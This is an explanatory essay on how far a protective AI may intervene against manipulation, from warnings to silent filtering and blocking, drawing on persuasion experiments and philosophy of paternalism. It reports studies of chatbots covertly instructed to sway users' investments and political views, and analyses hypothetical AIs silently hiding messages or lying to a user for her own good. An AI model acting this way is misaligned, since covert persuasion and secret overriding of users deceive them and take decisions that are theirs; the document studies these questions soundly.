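# How far an AI should go to protect people from manipulation, from warnings to blocking

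## Six ways an AI can step in against manipulation

A protective AI examines messages or conversations on a person's behalf and acts when it suspects manipulation. Spam filters and the scam warnings on mobile phones are simpler versions of it. Systems built on language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also follow a whole conversation, estimate what the other side wants, and write a reply. In this section, the user is the person being protected, and the sender is whoever wants the user to believe or do something. The sender may be a human, a company or another AI, and the user often can't tell which.

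Suppose a retired teacher has spent three weeks chatting online with an "adviser" she met in a pensions forum. The adviser is patient and well informed. This morning the adviser writes that a fund closes to new investors at midnight and she should move her savings today. Her protective AI can process the message before she reads it, and its options range from adding a small warning to removing the message. The adviser may be a fraud, or may be honest and right about the deadline, and the AI has to act without knowing which. Treating an honest message as manipulative is a false alarm, and letting a manipulative one through is a miss.

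### Manipulation and rational persuasion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion broadly as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. It then divides persuasion by how it works. Rational persuasion is open about its goals and relies on facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, so it succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting the facts. The study counts deception as a form of manipulation, but not coercion, which takes options away by force, or nudging, which changes how options are presented.

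Researchers disagree about whether manipulation has to be secret. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, define it as hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities in a person's beliefs, desires or emotions, and they contrast it with open advocacy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) more cautiously describes manipulation as often covert. That description fits the adviser's message better, because a definition that required secrecy would not cover the midnight deadline. The adviser may be hiding a commission on the sale, but the pressure to act today is open. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark that covers fifteen manipulation strategies, calls this false urgency, meaning time pressure that leaves a person no chance to reflect or cross-check. Akbulut and colleagues also count it among their eight manipulative cues, along with false promises and appeals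 to fear and guilt.

Emotional appeals are harder to judge. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 to govern its model Claude defines manipulation as influence by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. Its legitimate means include evidence, demonstrations, good arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. So an adviser who tells the teacher that her pension will run out at 80 may frighten her without manipulating her, if the claim is true and relevant to her decision. A protective AI that treated every frightening message as an attack would misapply this definition.

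Sources also differ on whether manipulation requires a bad outcome. Akbulut and colleagues separate process harm, the wrong done by subverting someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt works and the result is bad for the person. Their company's public announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), is looser. It describes manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices, which makes the bad outcome part of the definition. The European Union's AI Act also considers outcomes, prohibiting manipulative AI practices only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A protective AI has to judge the process because it needs to act before the harm occurs, for example before money leaves the person's account.

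A protective AI may find plenty of manipulative phrasing in a conversation and still not know whether the user is about to be persuaded. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues in a model's replies did not consistently predict whether it changed anyone's mind. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask a chatbot for everyday advice, and measured how far their beliefs moved. In some cases the chatbot had a hidden incentive. They then ran four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or grading persuasion on the transcripts, and the scores did not track the size of the belief change.

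### How persuasive AI has become

In text conversation, AI systems now persuade better than the best humans tested against them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it with an AI or a human persuader (the median chat lasted 14 minutes) and rated it again. The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat on a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved people another 4.6 points beyond that.

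Forty-three of the debaters came back for a second round after about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still lost to the AI by 4.1 points. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half to do it, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters fell to zero.

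Speed seems to matter because it lets the AI say more. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims in the conversation that were false.

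This makes it hard to draw a clear line between persuasion and manipulation. Thirty-seven claims look like evidence, and a listener can in principle examine and reject each one, but hardly anyone can do that in fifteen minutes. A sender could avoid every cue on Akbulut and colleagues' list and still leave the listener unable to weigh the claims, as rational persuasion requires.

The effect extended to money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children, and tested them against Claude Opus 4.6 in asking people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by just under 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence. The effect on opinions mostly faded. When the team surveyed participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from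 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That is somewhat reassuring for political opinion, but the teacher's transfer will stand even if her views have changed by next summer.

The experiment closest to her situation is the financial one by Akbulut and colleagues, one of nine studies with a total of 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants thought they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one, discussed the choice with an AI that was secretly promoting one of the funds, and then divided the money again. They could also stake a small bonus on the result. One version of the AI was told to use manipulative cues. Another had the same covert goal but was not told to use those cues, and was told not to deceive. A comparison group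 read one-sided information cards instead. Both versions of the AI got more people to switch sides and to stake their bonus than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions on either measure. The manipulative version did better only at strengthening a view that people already held or were neutral about. The stakes were tiny for ethical reasons, so we can't use the results to estimate how often people would hand over a pension, but they suggest that the covert aim of a conversation can matter as much as its tone.

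In all these studies, researchers paid the participants to have a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when the subject has to come up naturally. They built a chatbot, recruited registered voters in three American states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. Then they randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against the user's position on universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

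Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions in a group are spread). The one overt conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Expressed as a yes-or-no vote, the covert persuasion produced a shift of 1 percentage point, which is within the range of chance, and the overt conversation produced a shift of 21 points.

Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the covert message, even after the researchers added features to the site to steer talk towards economics. When the message did appear it was brief, with a median of 54 words on the subject against 212 in the overt chat. Low exposure doesn't explain everything, though, since participants whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to persuade them changed their views no more than the rest. The covert group also rated the chatbot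 as slightly more biased and was less willing to recommend it to a friend. Velez and colleagues say a determined company might be more persuasive, because their instruction was deliberately restrained and they did not train the model to persuade. But the study probably also made persuasion easier than it would be in practice, since they picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to change and paid people to keep using the chatbot.

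Together with the other experiments, this suggests that manipulation is a danger mainly in long conversations about one subject, and much less in stray remarks. A protective AI would therefore have little reason to police every opinion that reaches its user. It would have more reason to step in if, for example, three weeks of conversation about pensions ended in a request for money.

### Why alignment researchers took up the question

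Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want, came to manipulation through a worry that a perfectly loyal AI might be easy to turn against its users. The argument comes from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). The assumption is that for any strategy a hostile AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could use an analogous one and gain about as much. If that holds, people with loyal AI systems need not fall behind. Christiano described ways it could fail, including one he called "persuasion as fragility".

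If an AI's goal is "whatever Paul wants", an opponent can redirect it by changing what Paul wants, without breaking into the AI or harming Paul. Paul can protect himself by talking to people only under tightly controlled conditions. But Christiano doubted that people would accept this, because they want to keep talking to each other despite the risk.

The same thing can happen in a household. Suppose the teacher has an assistant that can access her bank account, is secure against intruders and obeys only her. The adviser convinces her, and at noon she tells the assistant to send the money. Nobody has hacked anything, and the assistant is working as designed.

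In the comments under the post, Wei Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do much worse than one that understands her goals and pursues them competently, especially when hostile AIs are around to exploit the mistakes. Christiano replied that by preferences he meant preferences on reflection, roughly what a person would want after thinking it through. Another commenter, riceissa, was understandably still confused by this. A person's views today will differ in many ways from the views she would hold after long reflection, so an AI that follows her reflective wishes is likely to displease her now. At noon the teacher wants the transfer, and someone has to guess whether she would still want it after a week's thought.

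Anthropic's constitution mostly favors deferring to the user as she is. Under it, Claude should respect people's right to reach their own conclusions through their own reasoning, and be wary of promoting its own views. Part of the stated reason is that one model talks to so many people that its nudges could shift a whole society's opinions. That concern applies fully to an AI meant to protect people from manipulation. If it can argue as fast and as densely as the systems Hackenburg and colleagues tested, it is one of the strongest persuaders its user will ever meet.

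### The six levels

Short of cutting the teacher off from other people, a protective AI has six kinds of response to the adviser's message, or six levels.

1. Flagging. The AI puts a short notice above the message, such as "Possible scam", with little or no explanation. The message itself stays as it was.
2. Context. Beside the message the AI shows facts about it: the adviser's account is five weeks old, no regulator lists the firm, and the message gives no source for the midnight deadline.
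3. Counter-arguments. The AI makes the case against moving the money. It points out that a sound investment will usually still be sound next week, and when she objects that the adviser has been right before, it answers the objection.
4. Friction. She can still send the money, but the AI holds the transfer until tomorrow morning, or first asks her to write down whom she is paying and why.
5. Silent filtering. The AI moves the message to a folder she never opens, or rewrites it so that the words about midnight are gone. It doesn't tell her at the time.
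6. Blocking. The AI stops the adviser's messages before they reach her, or refuses to make the transfer.

A real system could combine several of these levels, for example by holding the transfer overnight and showing her the facts about the firm in the meantime. Flags, context and counter-arguments give her more information and leave the decision to her. Friction delays her from acting on it. Silent filtering and blocking change what reaches her or what she can do, so she may never get to use her own judgment.

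If the adviser is honest, the harm depends on how the AI steps in. A flag makes her doubt the adviser for a moment and loses the adviser some goodwill. Friction could make her miss out on the fund. A silent filter may harm her more than that, and she wouldn't know to complain, because she would think the adviser had stopped writing.

### An earlier ladder

Public health has an older scheme of this kind, the "intervention ladder" in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health* (2007). Its eight rungs cover what a government can do about people's health. At the bottom, the government does nothing or only monitors. It can then provide information, enable choice (by building cycle lanes, for example), change the default option, offer incentives, impose disincentives, restrict choice and, at the top, eliminate choice, as when it compulsorily isolates patients with an infectious disease.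 Higher rungs need stronger justification. Under the report's related test of necessity, the government should take the least intrusive measure that would achieve its goal.

Some rungs have fairly close counterparts among the six levels. Context provides information, friction works like a disincentive, and blocking restricts or eliminates choice. Silent filtering fits less well. The closest rung is taking unhealthy ingredients out of food, but a government does that through regulations that anyone can read, while the teacher has no such rules to read about how her inbox is filtered.

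The Council remarks that doing nothing also needs a justification, since it is a choice with consequences for somebody. This applies directly to a protective AI, which makes a decision about her savings if it recognises the adviser's pattern and stays silent.

Dawson's *Snakes and ladders* (2016) argues that the ladder is not a useful model for policy, is likely to produce poor decisions, and conflicts with the values in the Council's own report. *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means* (2019) objects more specifically that the ladder measures everything by loss of individual freedom, so it has no room for other values or for the possibility that an intervention protects or expands freedom. This objection also applies to the six levels. An overnight hold on the transfer restricts the teacher this afternoon, but it may preserve most of the choices she will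 have for the rest of her life.

The six levels also don't become steadily more intrusive in every respect. Silent filtering takes none of the teacher's time or effort, so in that respect it is gentler than friction. But she can see the overnight hold, resent it and wait it out, whereas she never learns that a filtered message existed. Even blocking can be more open than silent filtering if the AI tells her what it stopped and how to lift the block. Comparing the levels therefore means asking whether the original is still available, whether she can see the intervention, whether it comes with reasons she can check, whether she can easily undo it, and who makes the final decision.

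## How to tell informing from replacing a person's judgment

Two philosophical debates bear on the difference between informing the teacher and deciding for her. The debate about paternalism concerns when someone may interfere with another person for that person's own good. The debate about authority concerns how far a person should set aside her own reasons once someone who knows better has given a verdict. The five questions for comparing the six levels come from these debates.

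### Withholding evidence for someone's own good

Paternalism means limiting people's choices, without their consent, to promote their interests. Jackson's *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?* gives the example of someone who hides the cake from a partner on a new diet. Epistemic paternalism aims to improve what a person believes. The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in 1991. His central case is a judge who keeps a defendant's criminal record from the jurors. The record is relevant, but the judge expects it to prejudice them and thinks they will reach a more accurate verdict without it.

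Croce's *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority* attributes two features to Goldman's version of epistemic paternalism. A more reliable party protects a less reliable one from error, and in doing so denies that person the chance to exercise judgment as they think best. In 2013 Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij developed this into three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient: the act interferes with a person's freedom to conduct her inquiry as she sees fit, the interferer doesn't consult her about it, and the purpose is to make her epistemically better off, for example by giving her more true beliefs or fewer false ones.

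Suppose the teacher's AI hides the adviser's message so that she won't believe in the midnight deadline. This meets all three conditions. It would meet them even if she would have welcomed the interference or the deadline turned out to be real, because the third condition concerns the purpose, not the result.

Jackson thinks Goldman's definition, which is about withholding evidence, is too narrow. People can also interfere with someone's inquiry by giving her evidence she didn't want, such as a diagnosis she asked not to hear. They can also control the order in which she receives evidence or influence how she weighs it. For example, a lecturer who presents two theories and then praises simplicity, but doesn't mention explanatory power, will steer the class towards the simpler theory without hiding either one. A protective AI could do the same when it adds context to a message. Five accurate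 but worrying facts about the adviser's firm would leave the message unchanged but might still determine what the teacher believes.

Jackson also prefers a test of consent to one of consultation, because someone who asks whether you want interference, hears that you don't, and goes ahead anyway has consulted you but still acted paternalistically. Croce reads the older consultation condition as already covering people who know someone's wishes and disregard them, which would leave little difference between the two tests. Interference also varies in degree, from a talkative neighbour who tells you more than you wanted to know, through selective presentation, to lying, brainwashing and threats. Jackson suggests counting only intentional and significant interference, but leaves open what makes it significant. A two-word flag would probably be insignificant by any sensible standard, but flagging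 every message from the same person might be significant.

Motive is a further difficulty. Goldman's judge presumably cares most about convicting the guilty and freeing the innocent, and wouldn't mind the jurors having false beliefs if those served justice better. Jackson concludes that if epistemic paternalism requires a purely epistemic motive, hardly any real case qualifies, and the jury case may not either. The same problem arises with a protective AI, because it hides the adviser's message to save the teacher's pension, and her beliefs matter mainly as a means to that.

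Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, turns this into a dilemma about why better beliefs should justify interference. One answer is that they contribute to well-being. But then epistemic paternalism is ordinary paternalism that works through beliefs, and its defenders have to accept that false beliefs are sometimes better for people. Bullock's examples include exaggerated official warnings about drugs, and placebos that work only if the doctor deceives the patient. By this reasoning, a protective AI could lie to the teacher, telling her that her adviser has a conviction for fraud, if that was the only way to save her pension.

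The other answer is that knowledge is valuable for its own sake. Bullock objects by imagining someone who plays you physics lectures while you sleep, so that you learn some quantum mechanics you have no interest in or use for. You could fairly complain about the secrecy even if you had wanted to learn the subject. Bullock admits that this half of the dilemma isn't devastating, because defenders can still explain how knowledge could outweigh the intrusion. The first half matters more for a protective AI, because protecting her savings may well justify some interference but gives the AI no particular reason to be honest with her.

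Ahlstrom-Vij proposed two tests for when epistemic paternalism is justified. First, those who interfere need evidence that everyone is highly likely to end up better off than under the alternatives. Second, their non-epistemic reasons must either support the interference or have no bearing on it. Bullock objects that no interference with a competent adult for her own sake passes the second test, because her claim to decide whether anyone interferes in matters that mainly affect her always counts against it. Bullock calls this claim personal sovereignty and thinks we have to weigh it against the benefits in each case. The first test is also hard for a protective AI to pass, since a filter that sometimes hides honest messages leaves some users worse off. Croce would accept strong reasons about the particular person in place of statistics, which suits an AI that has followed three weeks of that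 person's conversation.

### Substituting one judgment for another

Seana Shiffrin's account, from an article on contract law published in 2000, doesn't require that the interference be for the person's benefit. Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, quotes the full definition. A acts paternalistically towards B when A's behavior meets four conditions:

1. It aims to affect B, or the area over which B has legitimate control.
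2. It puts A's judgment or agency in the place of B's.
3. It concerns B's own interests, or other matters that are properly B's to control.
4. A does it because A regards A's own judgment or agency on the matter as better than B's, or as likely to be better.

Taking over someone's question in an academic discussion because you want to hear it put properly could count as replacing their judgment. So could the lie about the fraud conviction. The account explains why that lie wrongs the teacher even if it saves her money, which Bullock's first answer couldn't explain. The lie replaces her assessment of the adviser with the AI's, and this wrongs her even though the AI assesses advisers better than she does. In an example from the London School of Economics' *Identity Threat*, Tina influences where Ursula studies. Ursula may concede that Tina is better at choosing a course and still resent the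 influence, because being good at such choices doesn't entitle Tina to make them for her.

In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Cholbi (2016) builds on Shiffrin and argues that paternalism is wrong because it interferes with a person's rational will without her authorisation. Reasoning with her isn't paternalistic, because it works through that will, and neither is interference she consents to. On this account, a protective AI can argue with its user without replacing her judgment. But withholding information can be paternalistic even though it doesn't disturb her deliberation, because the person who withholds it is counting on what she will decide without it.

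Cholbi also ranks interferences by which of three powers they affect: recognising ends as worth choosing, selecting among them, and pursuing the ones selected. The more central the power is to someone's identity as an agent, the worse the interference. If we apply this loosely to the teacher's options, an overnight hold on her transfer affects only the third power, because she has already chosen and the hold delays her from acting. A filter that removes every mention of the fund interferes much earlier, because it keeps her from considering the fund.

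Shiffrin's fourth condition, that the paternalist regards its own judgment as better, fits software badly because a spam filter has no such attitude. Cornell's theory avoids this problem. He agrees with Shiffrin that paternalism is insulting, but he thinks the insult lies in what an act expresses rather than in its motive. If a park ranger bans climbing on some rocks only to protect the lichen, and there have been a few recent accidents there, climbers can still plausibly call the ban paternalistic. Similarly, a user who discovers that software has been hiding her letters can reasonably take it to mean that somebody thinks she can't be trusted with them, whatever its designers intended.

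Cornell denies that more force always makes paternalism worse. He compares two husbands, each with a partner who overworks and admits it. One intervenes forcefully. The other always respects his partner's choices, but he hides the BlackBerry where it's easy to forget, urges their daughter to ring the office and say she misses her parent, and sometimes doesn't pass on phone messages from work that he thinks can wait. Cornell finds the second husband more objectionable, although he is easier to resist. The husbands differ in more than force, since the second also interferes for longer and partly in secret, and Cornell grants that context matters a great deal. Still, withholding the phone messages is silent filtering, and being gentle doesn't seem to make it more acceptable.

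### Whose standards the substitute judgment follows

An AI that overrules the teacher might be applying its designers' idea of a sensible investment, or hers. *Internal and External Paternalism*, by Ben-Moshe, illustrates this distinction with two patients. The first is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood, but a doctor gives it anyway because society considers such religious beliefs mistaken. This is external paternalism, because the standard comes from outside the patient. The second, Mr. R., is paralysed from the neck down in a riding accident. A few days later, with full capacity to decide, he asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier, he had considered this kind of accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. A young doctor wants to refuse the request because Mr. R. isn't thinking in terms of his own long-held values.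 Refusing for that reason would be internal paternalism, because the standard comes from the patient.

Ben-Moshe adds that paternalism is easiest to justify when the standard is the person's own and she could recognise its authority by deliberating, rather than only after a head injury or a conversion. An interferer who sincerely believes she could do this will avoid interventions that damage her ability to deliberate. The interferer must also give way at some point. If Mr. R. has discussed his wish to die at length and still holds it, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really wants. If they keep insisting otherwise, they may be mistaken or bluffing.

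Suppose that in January the teacher told her AI never to let her invest with anyone she had met online. If the AI holds the transfer overnight for that reason, it is applying her own standard and she remains free to reconsider, but if it does so because it rates the fund too risky for retired people, it is applying someone else's standard. In either case, if it renewed the hold every evening, it would eventually be imposing a decision on her. This partly answers the puzzle about reflective preferences in the comments on Christiano's post. An AI may act on a guess about what she would want after a week's thought, but once the week has passed, it should follow what she says she wants.

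Many scams rely on a mistake about facts, and for those the older idea of soft paternalism may be enough. In John Stuart Mill's example, a person is about to cross a rotten bridge, and others may stop him long enough to make sure he knows its condition. Begon points out in *Recent Work on: Paternalism* that soft paternalism can justify a great deal of interference, because it also permits stopping people to check what they know, and because the threshold for trusting someone's choice may reflect existing mistrust of certain groups. An AI would be open to the criticism about mistrust if it held up a retired woman's payments more readily than a younger man's on the same evidence about the payee.

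### Adding a verdict to your reasons, or trading them for it

Suppose the AI hides nothing and tells the teacher that the offer is a scam. She can add this verdict to everything else she knows, or let it replace her own reasons. Philosophers call the second response pre-emption, and Linda Zagzebski has defended it for human authorities. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines whether we should treat AI systems the same way.

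The main argument for pre-emption is the AI's better track record. Suppose the AI judges 95 out of 100 messages correctly, the teacher judges 70 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about roughly 32 messages, and the AI will be right about 28 or 29 of those. If she overrules it in every fifth disagreement, without any special reason to, she will get about 90 messages right instead of the 95 she would get by always deferring. Relying on her own opinion even some of the time makes her less accurate, so it seems she should leave it out.

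But sometimes she does have information the AI lacks. Suppose she overrules it only in three such cases and is right in two of them. Her score rises to 96. Lange's first objection to pre-emption is that no authority has considered everything, and a system's general success may lead users to assume it has already taken their own reasons into account. His second is that pre-emption can keep people relying on a bad authority. This is a particular danger with AI, which can shape what its users see in ways they don't notice and shows none of the hesitation that might reveal a bad human expert. His third is that a user who receives a bare output gives up her own grounds for a belief and gets none in return. This objection applies fully to a flag, but less to a system that shows its evidence.

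Lange defends the total-evidence view, on which an AI's verdict is one reason that a user weighs together with her own. In practice he would have people defer to a system of proven reliability unless one of four things is true:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has shown itself reliable.
- There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees with it.
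- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

This makes his view closer to pre-emption than its name suggests. A user who follows Lange's rule will usually do the same thing as one who follows Zagzebski's. They differ only when one of the four conditions holds, and then Lange's user needs to be able to notice it. The teacher can't tell the AI about her brother's twenty years with the same firm, or ask her bank for a second opinion, if she doesn't know that the AI has reached a verdict. Lange thinks few current systems meet his standard, which includes regular reliability checks and a way for users to learn when they should stop deferring. He says narrow medical-imaging systems with rigorous clinical testing come close.

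### Being the source of one's own judgment

Catherine Elgin asks more of the user than Lange does. According to *Althea*, a study of AI fact-checking by Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), Elgin holds that a person judges responsibly only if she is the source of her own epistemic acts. A system that hands her a verified conclusion, however accurate, replaces her agency.

Croce describes a case in which a correct answer gets in the way of understanding. A famous, absent-minded mathematician advises a young colleague to work through a solved problem as if it were still open, so that he will fully understand it. A week later she has forgotten this, finds him working on the problem, and tells him the solution before he can speak. The solution is correct and she means to help, but he loses the chance to reach that understanding himself. A user whose AI deals with every scam for her may likewise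 never learn to recognise one. Lange worries similarly about doctors and engineers who always defer to their software.

Taken literally, Elgin's requirement would count a "Possible scam" flag as a substitute for the teacher's judgment, which seems too strict for one message among fifty in a morning's inbox. It works better as a way of sorting what an AI tells its user. "No regulator lists this firm" gives her something to reason from, "This is a scam" gives her somebody else's conclusion, and "Don't send the money" makes the decision for her. Marion Vorms examines this boundary between informing and instructing in a chapter that Bernal and Axtell (2020) introduce in *Epistemic Paternalism*. Experts are supposed to supply the best and most relevant information without encroaching on the other person's decision, and a common way to fail is to impose their own values on the listener. Vorms finds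 subtler dangers in complicated evidence, where someone has to work out what is relevant to what. An AI that states only facts still has to make such judgments when it chooses which facts to include.

### Deriving the five questions

Goldman's jurors can't weigh a criminal record they have never heard about, which is why we ask whether the original is still available. The total-evidence view also supports asking this, because the teacher may know something that changes the meaning of the adviser's message, and she can make the connection only if she can read it.

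An intervention's visibility matters because people can't consent to or refuse one they don't know about. Bernal and Axtell contrast jurors, who accept their role knowing that others will keep information from them, with people who don't know that anyone is interfering. The latter also can't use any of Lange's four grounds for withholding trust, and they have the same complaint as Bullock's sleeper.

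Elgin's requirement and Lange's third objection are both grounds for asking an AI to give its reasons, since a person who gets only a conclusion has nothing of her own to judge with. Cholbi's defence of rational persuasion also depends on reasons. She must also be able to check the reasons she is given. A protective AI that made claims as fast as the AI persuaders Hackenburg and colleagues tested would give her reasons in a form she couldn't use.

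The case for asking whether the person can easily undo the intervention is more mixed. Ben-Moshe requires the interferer to be ready to give way, and Lange requires that users be able to revise their trust, so both need interventions to be reversible. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the nudge, include in their definition that it must be "easy and cheap to avoid." But the second husband in Cornell's example was easy to resist and still behaved worse than the first. Being easy to undo or resist therefore counts in an intervention's favor but isn't enough to make it acceptable.

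The question of who has the last word comes most directly from Shiffrin, because anyone who makes the final decision on a matter that is properly the teacher's substitutes their judgment for hers. Bullock's idea of personal sovereignty also supports asking it. Elgin would add that having the last word means little if the teacher only ever approves the AI's conclusions.

### A spam folder and a courtroom

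The answers to the five questions can vary independently, as a comparison between an ordinary spam folder and a trial in which the judge excludes the defendant's criminal record shows.

| Question | Spam folder | Excluded evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the original still available? | Yes, usually for some weeks | Not to the jurors |
| Is the intervention visible? | The folder is, but no notice comes with each message | Jurors know that rules limit what they hear, but not what is missing |
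| Are checkable reasons given? | Seldom more than a line | To the lawyers, but not to the jurors |
| Can it be undone cheaply? | Yes, with a click | No |
| Who has the last word? | The user | The judge on the evidence, the jury on the verdict |

Courtroom rules seem far more intrusive to the person whose information is being controlled, because a juror can't retrieve the criminal record by opening a folder. *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics*, a 2001 law review article, describes such rules as "blindfolding" the jury. Dufraimont (2008) calls this approach counterintuitive because it seeks the truth by controlling what the people who must find it may see. The standard explanation is that jurors have no training in weighing evidence. In *Law*, Pritchard similarly says that the legal system doesn't trust jurors to weigh evidence correctly, and adds that some rules work against accuracy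 to protect innocent people from conviction.

There may be a better reason than distrust to withhold information from someone. Lester, Persico and Visschers (2008), in *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials*, built a mathematical model in which processing evidence takes jurors effort. Under that assumption, excluding relevant evidence can make the verdict more accurate. The same could be true for a tired person facing a long and clever sales conversation.

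In other ways the courtroom does better than a spam filter. Lawyers for both sides can argue about the exclusion before the judge rules, and a higher court may review the ruling. When a spam filter moves the adviser's email, nobody has argued the adviser's side, and the adviser doesn't find out. Jurors also know from the start that they won't hear some things, though they may not know why. An article in the National Law Review criticizes a typical instruction against looking things up online for telling jurors to resist the temptation without explaining why the justice system needs the restriction. The jury still decides whether the defendant is guilty, whatever the judge excludes.

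Whether the spam folder or the court is more intrusive depends on which question matters most in the situation. Someone worried about losing an important letter will prefer the spam folder, while someone worried about unaccountable decisions may prefer the court. Goldman's case also supports hiding the teacher's messages less than it first seems to. The jurors' beliefs determine what happens to another person, who has a strong claim to protection from their prejudices, whereas the teacher's own savings are at risk. Jurors also consent less freely than Bernal and Axtell suggest, at least where jury service is compulsory.

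### Nobody judges unaided

All of this may seem to assume that people think for themselves, which nobody really does. As Lange says, we rely on doctors, lawyers and auditors all the time, often without understanding any of their reasons. Bullock agrees with critics that the ideal of accepting only what you have found out for yourself is neither feasible nor attractive. Fabien Medvecky, another contributor to Bernal and Axtell's collection, goes further, arguing that interfering with one another's beliefs is ordinary and necessary, and that we should be suspicious of people who pass on information without thinking about it. Software was sorting the teacher's email long before she had a protective AI, and an editor chose the news she read this morning. If her judgment has always depended on other people's selections, it is hard to say what a silent filter would replace.

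The objection succeeds against self-sufficiency as an ideal, but Bullock's personal sovereignty doesn't depend on that ideal. A person can rely on others for nearly everything she knows and still have a claim to decide whom she relies on, and for what. When the teacher follows her doctor's advice, she knows she is doing so, and she can ask for the reasons, get a second opinion, or change doctors if the treatment fails. She still uses her own judgment to choose an adviser, even when she can't assess the advice. She can't make that choice about a filter she doesn't know about. If the filter makes a mistake, she can't trace the mistake to it, so she will go on relying on it.

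The difference is one of degree. Hardly anyone gets a second opinion about a sore throat, and many people never open their spam folder, so people often go years without reconsidering reliance they could revise. Consent given once is also hard to interpret. Jackson leaves open what people have to consent to before an interference stops being paternalistic, and a protective AI makes this a practical problem. If the teacher switched on a filter in January and told it to hide scams, she agreed to the practice, but not to losing this particular message from an adviser she hadn't yet met.

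A weekly list of everything the filter had hidden would help, because she could restore any message she wanted and change the settings if she kept finding honest ones. For most of her mail, that is probably enough to make relying on the filter her own choice. It wouldn't be enough for the adviser's message if the fund closed tonight and the list didn't arrive until Sunday.

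## Flagging: labels and short warnings

A flag would reach the teacher sooner than a weekly list. If her AI puts "Possible scam" above the adviser's message, she sees it well before midnight and can still read everything the adviser wrote. How well the flag protects her depends on how she responds, and experiments on flags have had very different results.

### From cue to scrutiny

The usual explanation of how a flag could work comes from consumer research, where Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model in 1994. In this model, people learn over their lives how others try to influence them and how to cope with it, but they use this knowledge only when they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. Once they do, the same words can take on a different meaning. The adviser's patience with the teacher's questions, which seemed kind, may now look like a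 sales technique.

A flag is a cue for that recognition. It protects the teacher only if she notices it, believes it, realises that someone may be trying to influence her, scrutinises the message more closely, and changes what she thinks or does as a result. Any of these steps can fail, and some experiments measured enough of them to show which one did.

### Labels that people believe but don't use

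Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested a type of AI label that several lawmakers have proposed. They asked 1,601 Americans to read a message in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told one group that the author was an expert AI model, another that it was a human policy expert, and a third nothing about the author. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points out of 100. In the group with the AI label, 94.6% of people believed the label, yet the group's support rose by almost exactly as much as support in the group without a label. The label also didn't change how accurate people thought the message was.

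The word "expert" may have lent the AI some authority. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports much the same result for a label that only identified a chatbot as AI. Support for a policy rose by 13.1 points among people who saw the label and by 12.6 among people who didn't. Afterwards 97.8% remembered the label correctly, but it hadn't made them any more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade did reduce persuasion, but that is closer to context than to a flag.

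Their reaction is fairly reasonable, because who wrote an argument doesn't change how good it is. A photograph, though, is evidence that something happened only if a camera recorded it, so learning that AI made the picture removes the evidence. Labels seem to work better on pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels reduced belief in the claims that AI-generated images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Labels that give a verdict on the claim itself can also work. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes research in which warning labels cut belief in false headlines by nearly 30%, and by 12.9% even among people with no trust in fact-checkers.

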